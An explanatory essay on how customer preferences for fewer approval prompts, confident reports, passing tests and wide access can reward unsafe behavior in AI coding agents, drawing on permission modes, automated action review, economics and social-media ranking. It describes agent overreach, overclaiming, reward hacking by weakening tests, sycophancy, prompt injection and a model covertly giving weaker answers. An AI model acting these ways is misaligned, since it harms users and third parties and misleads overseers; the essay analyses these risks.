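# Customer preferences that reward unsafe behavior in AI agents

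## How customer preferences reach an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. The companies that sell agents watch what customers use, praise and abandon, and adjust the product accordingly. This usually helps everyone, since few people want an agent that breaks things, but some of the qualities customers like also make harm more likely. For example, an agent that never stops to ask for approval is pleasant to work with, but it can delete files without anyone checking first. Anyone who builds or buys an agent has to decide which customer signals should shape it.

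### One coding session

Suppose a programmer opens Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, in a project folder and types "fix the failing tests". Tests are small programs that check whether the rest of the code does what it should. Anthropic's documentation uses this request as an example and lists six steps the agent might take: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again.

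The model only produces text, so it acts by writing tool calls, each of which requests a single action, such as reading a file or running a command. Software around the model carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another tool call. Through these calls, the agent can run any command that the programmer could run from the same terminal. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the programmer can undo a bad edit. It can't do the same for a database or a live website, where a wrong command may be permanent.

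This is why Claude Code can stop and show a permission prompt, a request that a person approve an action before it runs. In Anthropic's Manual mode, the agent may read the project's files freely, but the programmer must approve the first test run, the edit and the second test run, unless they have approved such actions in advance. Three approvals are easy to give, but a day of real work can require dozens or hundreds. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that nobody can start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps stopping for approval. The usual result is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention because they must approve many similar requests.

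One remedy is automated review, in which a second model, rather than a person, checks the agent's actions and blocks those it judges risky. Anthropic's version, auto mode, allows reads and ordinary edits inside the project and sends most other actions to the second model. That model sees the user's messages and the actions the agent has requested. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent's explanations are removed so that it can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. After a block, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval.

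The programmer can also choose bypass mode, in which the agent usually acts without permission prompts or an automated check in their place. A few catastrophic commands, such as deleting the whole home directory, still bring up a prompt, but Anthropic has added a setting, CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS, that turns off those prompts too. The company advises people to use bypass mode only in an isolated environment where the agent can't damage the host machine. It also asks them, in a dialog the first time they start bypass mode, to accept responsibility for what the agent does.

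OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, ended up with much the same options. Until April 2026, its users had to choose between frequent approvals and a Full Access mode with less oversight, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI then added a separate agent that approves or denies actions in the user's place.

Much of what these checks have to catch is overreach, where the agent goes beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, a user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked through the jobs there, picked the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. Overreach like this is hard to spot because it doesn't look hostile. The agent interpreted the goal reasonably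 but took a step the user had never approved.

The session ends with a short report in which the agent states what was wrong, what it changed and that the tests now pass. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a session like this one stops when the agent judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. A busy programmer may read little besides the report. Claude Code records every tool call and result, so someone could check the report against that record. Automated review does not make this comparison, because it checks actions before they run and ignores the agent's prose by design.

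### Who counts as the customer

The programmer is only one of the people a vendor might call the customer. The programmer sees the prompts, picks the mode and gives the thumbs up or down.

A developer who builds on a model makes different choices. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a software kit that lets developers put the same loop inside another application and control its tools, permissions and spending limits. The developer decides whether the application asks anyone for permission, and people who use it may not know that permission prompts exist.

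Vendors sell agents to the companies that pay for them largely on output. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25% more code changes for review, though that may partly reflect which programmers choose auto mode. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode for a different reason, which was that permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward skipping the checks entirely. Gusto and its engineers were both customers, but they wanted different things from the same product.

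An administrator settles such conflicts by setting policy. Garner Health, for example, used central settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. An administrator can also forbid bypass mode or auto mode, or require approval for particular connectors, which let an agent read or act in another service, such as email or a company database. Anthropic designed the approval requirement to hold even when the user has chosen bypass mode. In a one-person business, the same person fills all these roles, so the distinctions matter much less.

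People who aren't customers in any sense can also lose out, such as the colleague whose job the agent nearly deleted or the patients whose records are in a database it can reach. External harm is loss that falls on anyone other than the customer who chose the product or setting. People who aren't customers don't rate the product or have a subscription to cancel, so their losses show up in customer data only if a customer happens to care. A programmer who accepts responsibility in the bypass dialog can't consent on the colleague's behalf.

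### How a preference changes behavior

One way customer preferences reach an AI agent is through training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some of those signals can come from customers' ratings or usage. Each is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for what a developer wants, as clicks stand in for satisfaction. For coding tools, one such proxy is the acceptance rate, the share of an assistant's suggestions that users accept when they are offered.

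In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or flattered users excessively, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. ChatGPT was a chatbot, but users' ratings of an agent's sessions could feed into training in the same way.

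Customer preferences also reach an agent through product defaults and features, which change the software around the model. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for its Pro, Max and Team subscribers, citing among its reasons that users approved 97% of permission prompts and started a quarter of interactive sessions in bypass mode. No customer had to request the change. Anthropic inferred the preference from what users clicked and combined it with safety test results.

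The remaining route is competition from rival products, where the prospect of customers leaving is enough to influence a developer. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" inside OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report from employees' accounts that Turley described the greatest competitive pressure the company had ever seen and wrote that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. This is good evidence of pressure on a safer product, but weaker evidence of what the pressure changed. In the same month, though, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signaled that ChatGPT could be friendlier again.

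Switching between coding agents is easy, and vendors work to make it easier. Tech Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic Coding War* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI offered companies two free months of Codex and a tool that moved their setup over in one click. Within hours, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50%. Neither move had anything to do with safety, but a vendor that can lose customers this quickly is probably less willing to keep a safeguard that annoys them.

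How a preference reaches an agent affects how easily people can undo the resulting behavior. An administrator can reverse a default by changing one setting, but a tendency that came from training is present in every product built on the model, and the customer may not know about it.

### When a preference rewards unsafe behavior

A preference rewards unsafe behavior when customers choose a behavior or rate it more highly even though it raises expected harm to themselves or others. Expected harm is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose skipping approval prompts raises the chance that a session destroys a database from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, which increases expected harm from that cause tenfold. If most customers in the other 9,999 of every 10,000 sessions are pleased to finish sooner, average ratings could still rise.

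A customer can fit the definition without being careless or even wrong. For example, it can be sensible to accept a small risk to one's own files to save a lot of time. Bypass mode adds very little expected harm in a sealed-off container with nothing valuable inside, so preferring it there hardly counts as rewarding unsafe behavior.

The definition also needs a comparison, because a behavior raises harm only relative to some alternative. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip every check, but arguably a step back for someone who reads each prompt carefully. The same preference for fewer interruptions can therefore make a customer more or less safe, depending on how carefully they would otherwise check.

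People can also object to a safeguard without demanding unsafe behavior, as when they want a tool either to do the job or to admit that it won't. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, researchers and developers were furious to find a paragraph in the safety documentation revealing that the model would quietly give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that within about a day the company said it would make the restriction visible. It did not remove the restriction. Some critics objected to the limit itself, but much of the anger was about concealment.

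It also matters whether someone has measured what people say they want or what they choose, since the two often differ. In XDA Developers' *Codex CLI felt safer than Claude Code*, a developer found that Codex's tighter permissions felt safer and prevented unintended changes, but kept using Claude Code for daily work because Codex broke established habits. This is one person's anecdote, but a survey would have recorded a preference for safety that the usage data would have contradicted.

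It is much harder to observe what people would choose if they saw the consequences, but the GPT-4o update gives a hint. Before release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back daily. After release, the most vocal users hated it. The two groups were not the same people, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, though it fits the diagnosis in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

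Long-term satisfaction is a better guide to what customers would want on reflection, but it doesn't directly measure harm to other people. Showing customers a risk they couldn't see may change their choice. But when the loss falls on somebody else, even a fully informed customer might choose the same risky behavior again. Better feedback won't fix that problem, which requires a rule, legal liability or a vendor willing to refuse.

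Four customer preferences could plausibly reward unsafe behavior in agents, and all of them can arise in the session with the failing tests. Programmers like an agent that acts without asking, because every prompt takes time and breaks their concentration. They also welcome a confident report of success at the end of a long task, which can encourage overclaiming, or reporting work or success that the agent's own record contradicts. Customers also want to see the tests pass, and an agent can achieve this by weakening the test or by writing code that recognizes the test's inputs and returns the expected answers. Both shortcuts are forms of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training or test measure without doing what its designers wanted it to capture.

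The last preference is for an agent with wide autonomy and access, one that can work for hours across someone's email, files and company data. This access can expose the agent to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads to make it act against its user. Each new connector can bring in more content written by strangers. For example, if a customer connects an agent to an inbox, anyone with the address can send text that the agent may read.

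## Testing whether a preference conflicts with safety

To tell whether a preference conflicts with safety, one can take the failure that it makes more likely and ask four questions:

1. Can the customer see the failure?
2. Does it appear before they rate the product or renew?
3. Do they bear the loss?
4. Do they judge its probability correctly?

If all four answers are yes, customers' own choices will usually limit the failure. A preference for short answers passes this test because when answers get too short, the customer notices at once, is the one inconvenienced, and complains. If any answer is no, customers' choices may be a misleading signal, and economists had explained how this happens long before anyone sold an AI agent.

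### Failures the customer can't see

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how bad products can drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. Good and bad used cars sell at the same price, so owners of good cars tend to keep them. That lowers the average quality of the cars on sale, so buyers offer less. In Akerlof's numerical example, buyers value every car at one and a half times what its owner does, yet no cars are sold. At any price, the cars on offer are worth on average only half that price to their owners, and therefore three quarters of it to buyers.

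Careful AI agents could disappear from the market in a similar way. If buyers can't tell which vendors spend money on preventing accidental deletions, the vendors that do have higher costs but can't raise their prices to cover them.

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence" for qualities that customers can't judge even after a purchase. Car repair is the standard example. The buyer of a used car learns its condition by driving it, but a repair customer knows only that the car runs again, not whether it needed a new part or whether the mechanic fitted one. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) mentions a survey estimating that more than half of auto repairs are unnecessary. A coding agent likewise diagnoses the problem, makes the repair and describes the work, and a customer who can't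 read code knows only that the program now runs.

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, competition can keep such experts honest, but only under fairly strict conditions. Customers must be alike, it must be impractical to get a diagnosis from one expert and the repair from another, and either customers must be able to verify what the expert did or the law must make the expert liable for inadequate work. AI agents meet these conditions unevenly. Their customers differ widely, from hobbyists to hospitals. The session record makes the work verifiable in principle, but only for someone with the time and skill to read it.

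In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) modeled two competing repair shops whose customers differed in patience and in the cost of seeking a second opinion. They found no equilibrium without fraud. Their model is specific to services with waiting lines, so it doesn't carry over directly to software, but it does show that being able to switch to a rival doesn't always prevent fraud.

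### Failures that appear too late

A vendor that cuts corners might still expect its reputation to suffer eventually. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980) calculates the price premium needed for that expectation to keep a seller honest. If a good product costs K to supply and the worst product the seller could pass off as good costs K₀, a seller who cheats saves K − K₀ once and then loses its good reputation. At an interest rate of r per period, the price must include a premium of r(K − K₀) in every period to deter cheating, because a permanent stream of that size is worth exactly what cheating would save.

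The longer customers take to notice carelessness, the larger the premium must be. Suppose a careful agent costs $20 a month per customer to supply, a careless one costs $10, and interest is 1% a month. If customers discover carelessness after one month, a premium of 10 cents is enough. If they discover it after two years, the premium must be about $2.70. If they have only a 1% chance of discovering it each month, the premium must be $10. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something customers may not detect even after purchase.

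An AI agent's failure can come long after the customer has rated it. A user may click thumbs up within seconds of a session ending, and a subscription may renew monthly, but a password that the agent copied into a public file might do no damage until the following year. By then, few people would trace the loss to that session. In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, Shapiro (1982) showed more generally that because reputation rewards quality only after a delay, sellers choose lower quality than they would if customers could see it immediately. The delay also affects customers' choices, since people tend to give immediate rewards more weight than later costs, as O'Donoghue and Rabin modeled.

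### Losses that fall on someone else

In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou gives the classic account of external harm, in which one person provides a paid service to another and incidentally harms third parties who cannot get compensation. The buyer and seller can both be fully informed and satisfied. Their gain from the deal, which Pigou called the private net product, is larger than society's gain, and self-interest leads people to pursue the private gain.

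The same logic applies when someone else has agreed to cover the loss. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, used it to explain why people ignore advice about passwords. Major American banks promised to refund money stolen from online accounts, so a customer who chose a weak password was mostly risking the bank's money. Similarly, if an employed programmer's agent deletes a company database, the company loses the data and its clients lose the service, while the programmer may lose little more than a weekend of free time. Whether the customer bears the loss therefore depends on whether the programmer or the company made the choice.

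### Risks that people misjudge

Even customers who would bear the whole loss may choose badly if they misjudge how likely it is. Epple and Raviv (1978), in *Product Safety*, found that consumers' knowledge plays a major role in how safe a product is. If customers underestimate a danger, they won't pay enough to avoid it, and a seller has little reason to reduce it.

One remedy is strict liability, which makes the seller pay for losses whether or not it was at fault. The seller then has to count the true risk as a cost. *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* confirms that this leads to the right level of safety even when consumers underestimate losses. But sellers with market power already produce too little, and the paper adds that if that power is great enough, it is better to make them pay only when they were negligent. This may matter for AI, where a few companies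 lead the market.

Users can judge a risk better than experts do, and those who ignored advice about phishing arguably did. Herley estimated that phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving up their passwords, caught about 0.37% of users a year. If each victim spent ten hours cleaning up, the average user lost 2.2 minutes a year. Following the advice to inspect web addresses, at a minute a day, would take each user 365 minutes a year, over 160 times as long.

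### The cost of reviewing one action

Herley's rule was that the burden of a precaution should be smaller than the harm it prevents on average. The rule can also be used to weigh the burden of a permission prompt against the harm it prevents.

Suppose that reviewing an action costs the user c in time. The action is dangerous with probability p, and a review catches a dangerous action with probability h. A dangerous action that goes ahead costs the user L_u and other people L_o. One review then saves the user p·h·L_u on average, so a self-interested user skips it when c is greater than that. Counting everyone's losses, a review saves p·h·(L_u + L_o), and skipping it is harmful overall when c is less than that. The user's preference conflicts with safety when c lies between the two thresholds:

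p·h·L_u < c < p·h·(L_u + L_o)

Suppose, for example, that a review takes 5 seconds of a programmer's time at $90 an hour, so c is 12.5 cents. Suppose also that one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and that it would cost the user $5,000 and other people another $20,000. The catch rates are measurements from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 89% for auto mode.

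| Catch rate | Saving to the user | Saving to everyone | Outcome if a review costs $0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (people after 50 or more prompts) | $0.025 | $0.125 | User skips; the review only breaks even overall |
| 13.6% (people on average) | $0.068 | $0.34 | User skips, at other people's expense |
| 89% (auto mode) | $0.445 | $2.225 | User has reason to review |

When a programmer's own files are the only thing at risk, L_o is zero. At the average human catch rate, each review costs 12.5 cents and saves 6.8 cents, so the programmer can reasonably skip it and a vendor can allow that. Skipping becomes harmful overall only once other people stand to lose more than about $4,200. With $20,000 of their money at stake, even this weak review is worth 34 cents, but the programmer still has no selfish reason to do it.

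With these figures, a review has to catch at least 25% of dangerous actions to be worth the user's time, but the testers caught only about 17% even early in a session. A reviewer as good as auto mode would easily exceed that 25% threshold with the same user and risks. People may skip prompts because the prompts are too ineffective to deserve their attention, and a vendor might mistake this for not caring about safety. The better response is to improve the safeguard or use it more selectively. If software could screen out enough routine actions that one in 100 of the rest was dangerous, a review at the 13.6% catch rate would save the user $6.80 on average.

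The calculation can account for misjudged risk by replacing p with the user's estimate of it. Someone who thinks that one action in 100,000 is dangerous would value the 89% review at 4.5 cents and skip it, even though it would save them 44.5 cents. Showing them the true figure could correct that mistake, but it wouldn't make them count the $20,000.

### Where the model can mislead

Averages work poorly for rare catastrophes. A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $5,000 and a 1-in-10-million chance of losing $5 million both average 50 cents, but a small business would survive only the smaller loss. That business would be sensible to pay well over 50 cents to avoid the larger one. Bankruptcy also moves losses onto other people. If the business has $1 million, the other $4 million of the larger loss falls on its creditors and clients, so that amount belongs in L_o.

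Herley warned against reasoning from worst cases, because the worst case can be hundreds of times the average harm, which makes almost any precaution look worthwhile. This is a fair criticism of advice about phishing, where banks refunded most of the money, but it applies less to an agent that can destroy a company's only copy of its data.

The model also wrongly treats reviews as independent. Because of approval fatigue, each extra prompt makes later ones less valuable. Two reviewers may also miss the same things. If their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, Anthropic's testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed, but they caught 6. Under the example's assumptions, adding a person behind auto mode would cost 12.5 cents of time and save everyone combined about 1.4 cents.

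Failures can also be correlated across customers. Thousands of companies may run the same model, so one flaw could cause the same mistake at many of them within days. The average loss per action would not change, but an insurer or a vendor would have to pay for all the losses at once.

The hardest number to find is p. Herley had the same problem with passwords because nobody knew how often weak ones led to a break-in. Anthropic reports that in one sample, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But the sample included only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, so neither figure measures how often an ordinary action is dangerous.

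Even without a value for p, one can calculate the range in which a user's preference conflicts with safety. With the example's other figures and the average human catch rate, review is worthwhile for the user if more than about one action in 5,400 is dangerous, and for everyone together if more than about one in 27,000 is. The conflict lies between those two rates. They differ by a factor of five because the total loss is five times the user's own, whatever a review costs and however well it works. A buyer who can't estimate p may still be able to estimate how much of the loss would fall on other people. The larger that share is, the less one can learn from users' choices about whether a safeguard is worth keeping.

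## What engagement-ranked feeds show about choosing a metric

Social media companies relied on users' choices long before anyone sold an AI agent. For more than a decade, they have decided what to show people mainly by engagement, meaning actions such as clicking, liking, replying or watching. Company statements, leaked documents and independent experiments give a detailed picture of the results.

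### How a recommender ranks a feed

A recommender system chooses which posts or videos a user sees, and in what order. For each candidate item, it predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results, and puts the items with the highest totals at the top. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

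The weights can matter as much as the predictions. Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a comment is worth 30. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.1% chance of commenting on it, the photo scores 0.13. A political insult with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.32, so the feed ranks it first, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo.

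Companies chose these measures because they are good for business and every user produces them constantly at no extra cost. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop with 18 experts, most of them from large platforms, and found strong evidence that engagement ranking keeps people coming back. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. In 2020, switching some users to a mostly chronological feed reduced their time on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10% over three months.

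### YouTube's move to watch time

YouTube used to recommend videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a 2021 post by YouTube, describes a tennis fan who keeps clicking on what look like Wimbledon highlights but gets videos of people in their bedrooms talking about the match. In 2012 the company began to favor videos that people went on watching. Views immediately fell by 20%, but YouTube accepted the drop because it considered watch time a better measure. It explained at the time, "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier."

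But people also stay up late watching videos they later regret. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only the time spent on videos they rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Since few people answer surveys, it trained a model to predict everyone else's ratings.

Ratings also failed to measure accuracy, because a viewer can be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, YouTube has human evaluators judge accuracy and reputation, and their judgments can override what viewers click, watch and rate. One of YouTube's directors, quoted by PPC Land, now says that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value".

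### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told Facebook's product teams to stop focusing on relevant content and start helping people have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Mosseri (2018) explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the News Feed would now favor posts that people were likely to discuss with their friends. The company cited research suggesting that passive viewing was bad for well-being, and Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on the site. Facebook also had a commercial motive. According to Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, internal documents show that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that staff feared users would eventually leave.

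Facebook then had to turn "meaningful" into a number. It built the first version of the metric in just over a month, according to an internal note obtained by CNN Business. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. By the company's own measures, the change worked. Time spent fell, as predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved.

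Publishers and political parties soon noticed that arguments also produce comments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties had a reason to blame Facebook for their own tone, but Facebook's researchers independently found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Many users told Facebook in the summer of 2018 that their feeds had got worse, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal test in which the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%.

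A standard A/B test would probably have missed the parties' response. Both groups see posts from the same publishers, so if publishers write angrier posts to suit the new ranking, both groups see them and the comparison shows no difference.

Facebook found the change hard to reverse. In spring 2020 it stopped boosting civic and health posts that were likely to be reshared in long chains, because tests had shown that doing so reduced false content. When staff proposed the same for other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to an internal memo that called the new metric MSI, wouldn't launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* recounts that the company did eventually cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero.

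### How more engagement can leave users worse off

Advertising gives a platform a reason to seek more of its users' attention, but the problem can arise even when a platform cares only about its users' welfare, as *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) showed. In the paper's example, a party host sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

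In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's judgment counts as the user's welfare. A visit has two phases:

1. At first, the reflective self is getting something out of the visit. After each item it wants to continue with probability q, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. An item is worth v on average and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.
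2. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the impulsive self moves on to another item whenever the last one was tempting. If that happens with probability m, this phase adds m/(1 − m) items on average. They are worth nothing and still cost W each.

Adding the two phases gives:

Items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

Value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m)

In the paper, m is the "moreishness" of the content. The reflective self knows what a typical visit is like and stays away altogether if the expected value is negative.

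Suppose that W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9. The table shows what happens if the platform makes its content more tempting, or instead makes it hold the reflective self's interest for longer.

| Content | Items viewed per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Not tempting (m = 0) | 10 | 5 |
| More tempting (m = 0.5) | 11 | 4 |
| Very tempting (m = 0.8) | 14 | 1 |
| As tempting as users will tolerate (m = 0.83) | 15 | 0 |
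| Still more tempting (m = 0.9) | 0, because the user quits | 0 |
| Not tempting, but interesting for longer (q = 0.93) | 14 | 7 |

The platform sees only the middle column. A visit of 14 items could mean that the user gains 7 or gains 1, and the platform can't tell which from the length of the visit. If it keeps increasing temptation for as long as engagement rises, it ends up at 15 items, where the user gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only temptation varies. If temptation increases one step further, the most engaged users suddenly delete their accounts.

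Content that is hard to resist may also be more enjoyable, so temptation isn't always bad. If v rises by 0.4 as m goes from 0 to 1, the user is best off at m = 0.5, with visits of 11 items. Up to that point, a platform that increases engagement also benefits its users. Beyond it, engagement keeps rising until visits reach about 18.6 items, where the value to the user is again zero.

The model generously assumes that users foresee how a visit will go, including the part they can't resist, and stay away if it isn't worthwhile overall. It also includes only users, so it covers mistakes about what they want but not harm to other people.

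### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested whether people want the tweets that engagement ranking shows them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users of Twitter (now X). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Because the chronological tweets came only from accounts participants chose to follow, the comparison helped separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of those choices.

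The table gives the difference between the engagement-ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, which measure how much the chronological tweets varied.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
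| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets. Politics was the only topic where they wanted those tweets less than the chronological ones. This fits the idea that engagement is a good guide to what people want for some kinds of content and a bad guide for others.

The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked feed, but it mostly removed hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want corrected for impulse but did little for the people the tweets attacked. The feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen by engagement, so a real platform might find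 more civil tweets from the other side.

### Evidence that complicates the story

Even if engagement ranking makes feeds angrier, turning it off may not make people less hostile. In 2020, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months and found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a related experiment with 23,377 users. The researchers cut the content that people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and none of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably. The chronological feed in the first experiment also increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources, by 70% on Facebook, because the normal ranking also penalized low-quality content.

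*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the missing effect. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching it off for people who had been using it had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off. An experiment that only removes a ranking system can therefore miss the effects the system has already had. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarization, meaning how much people dislike the other party.

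More targeted changes did have an effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, moved posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes down the X feeds of some users for a week. Those users' feelings toward the other party warmed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Moving such posts up cooled other users' feelings by about 2.5 points. The 1,256 participants' engagement didn't change significantly either way, so X may gain little engagement by showing these posts.

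*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gave 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X either their normal feed or one of five alternatives for six months. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between users' feelings about the two political parties by about 1.5 points out of 100. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so platforms can sometimes reduce harm without losing engagement. However, users reported slightly worse experiences with the alternatives, particularly those that added news or challenged political stereotypes. A company that judged the feeds by user satisfaction might therefore have rejected a change that made users less hostile.

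All these effects are small, and experiments on individual users can't show what would happen if a whole platform changed and its publishers adapted. The evidence that engagement ranking selects content people don't want is stronger than the evidence that it has made them more hostile.

### What platforms added to engagement

The experts convened by Cunningham and colleagues concluded that platforms could retain more users by combining engagement with other signals. They thought the two most promising were survey questions about a single item, such as whether a post was worth the user's time, and quality scores that don't depend on the viewer, such as an accuracy rating or a clickbait penalty. Many of the experts worked for the platforms and much of their evidence is private, though some striking examples are public.

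When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was higher than among users whom the company had left on the old ranking for comparison. Facebook did the reverse, removing some quality penalties for a random group of users. After a month they were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before launch, and a test that short would probably have given the wrong answer in both cases.

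Surveys are hard to use as a metric. People almost always choose a four or five on a five-point scale, and small changes in wording alter their answers. One platform's predictions of survey answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers, where 1 would be perfect. Several platforms said their survey predictions correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

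Letting users adjust the ranking helps only a little, because on most platforms no more than a few percent do. When Meta let people hide like counts on posts, 0.72% did so, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Anyone who judged demand by the first figure would have badly underestimated how many people were content without the counts.

### How far the comparison with agents holds

Agents make money differently from feeds. Customers usually pay by subscription or by use, and they want finished work. On a flat subscription, a longer session costs the vendor more to run and brings in no extra revenue, so the vendor has little reason to prolong it. A programmer judging a finished program is also closer to the reflective self than someone scrolling through a feed is.

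The platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model went wrong without any financial motive, because it treated users' behavior as a measure of their welfare. Agent vendors can make the same mistake. OpenAI did so with thumbs-up clicks on GPT-4o, and Cursor, which sells a code editor, has trained a model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Session length is even harder to interpret for an agent than for a feed, because six hours with a coding agent may mean that it is doing a large job well or that it keeps breaking what it has just fixed.

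Agents may also adapt to a bad metric faster than publishers did. Facebook's ranking changed what people posted only after publishers had worked out what it rewarded. When a vendor trains an agent on a metric, the training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, even if nobody has worked out what that behavior is.

Surveys will probably help less with agents than with feeds. A Twitter user can read a tweet and say whether they want more like it, but someone whose agent has copied a password into a public file may not notice and may rate the session highly. A better option for agents, equivalent to YouTube's human evaluators, is a check that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, such as whether the agent accessed or changed anything outside its task. Vendors can make these checks because an agent's tool calls leave a record.

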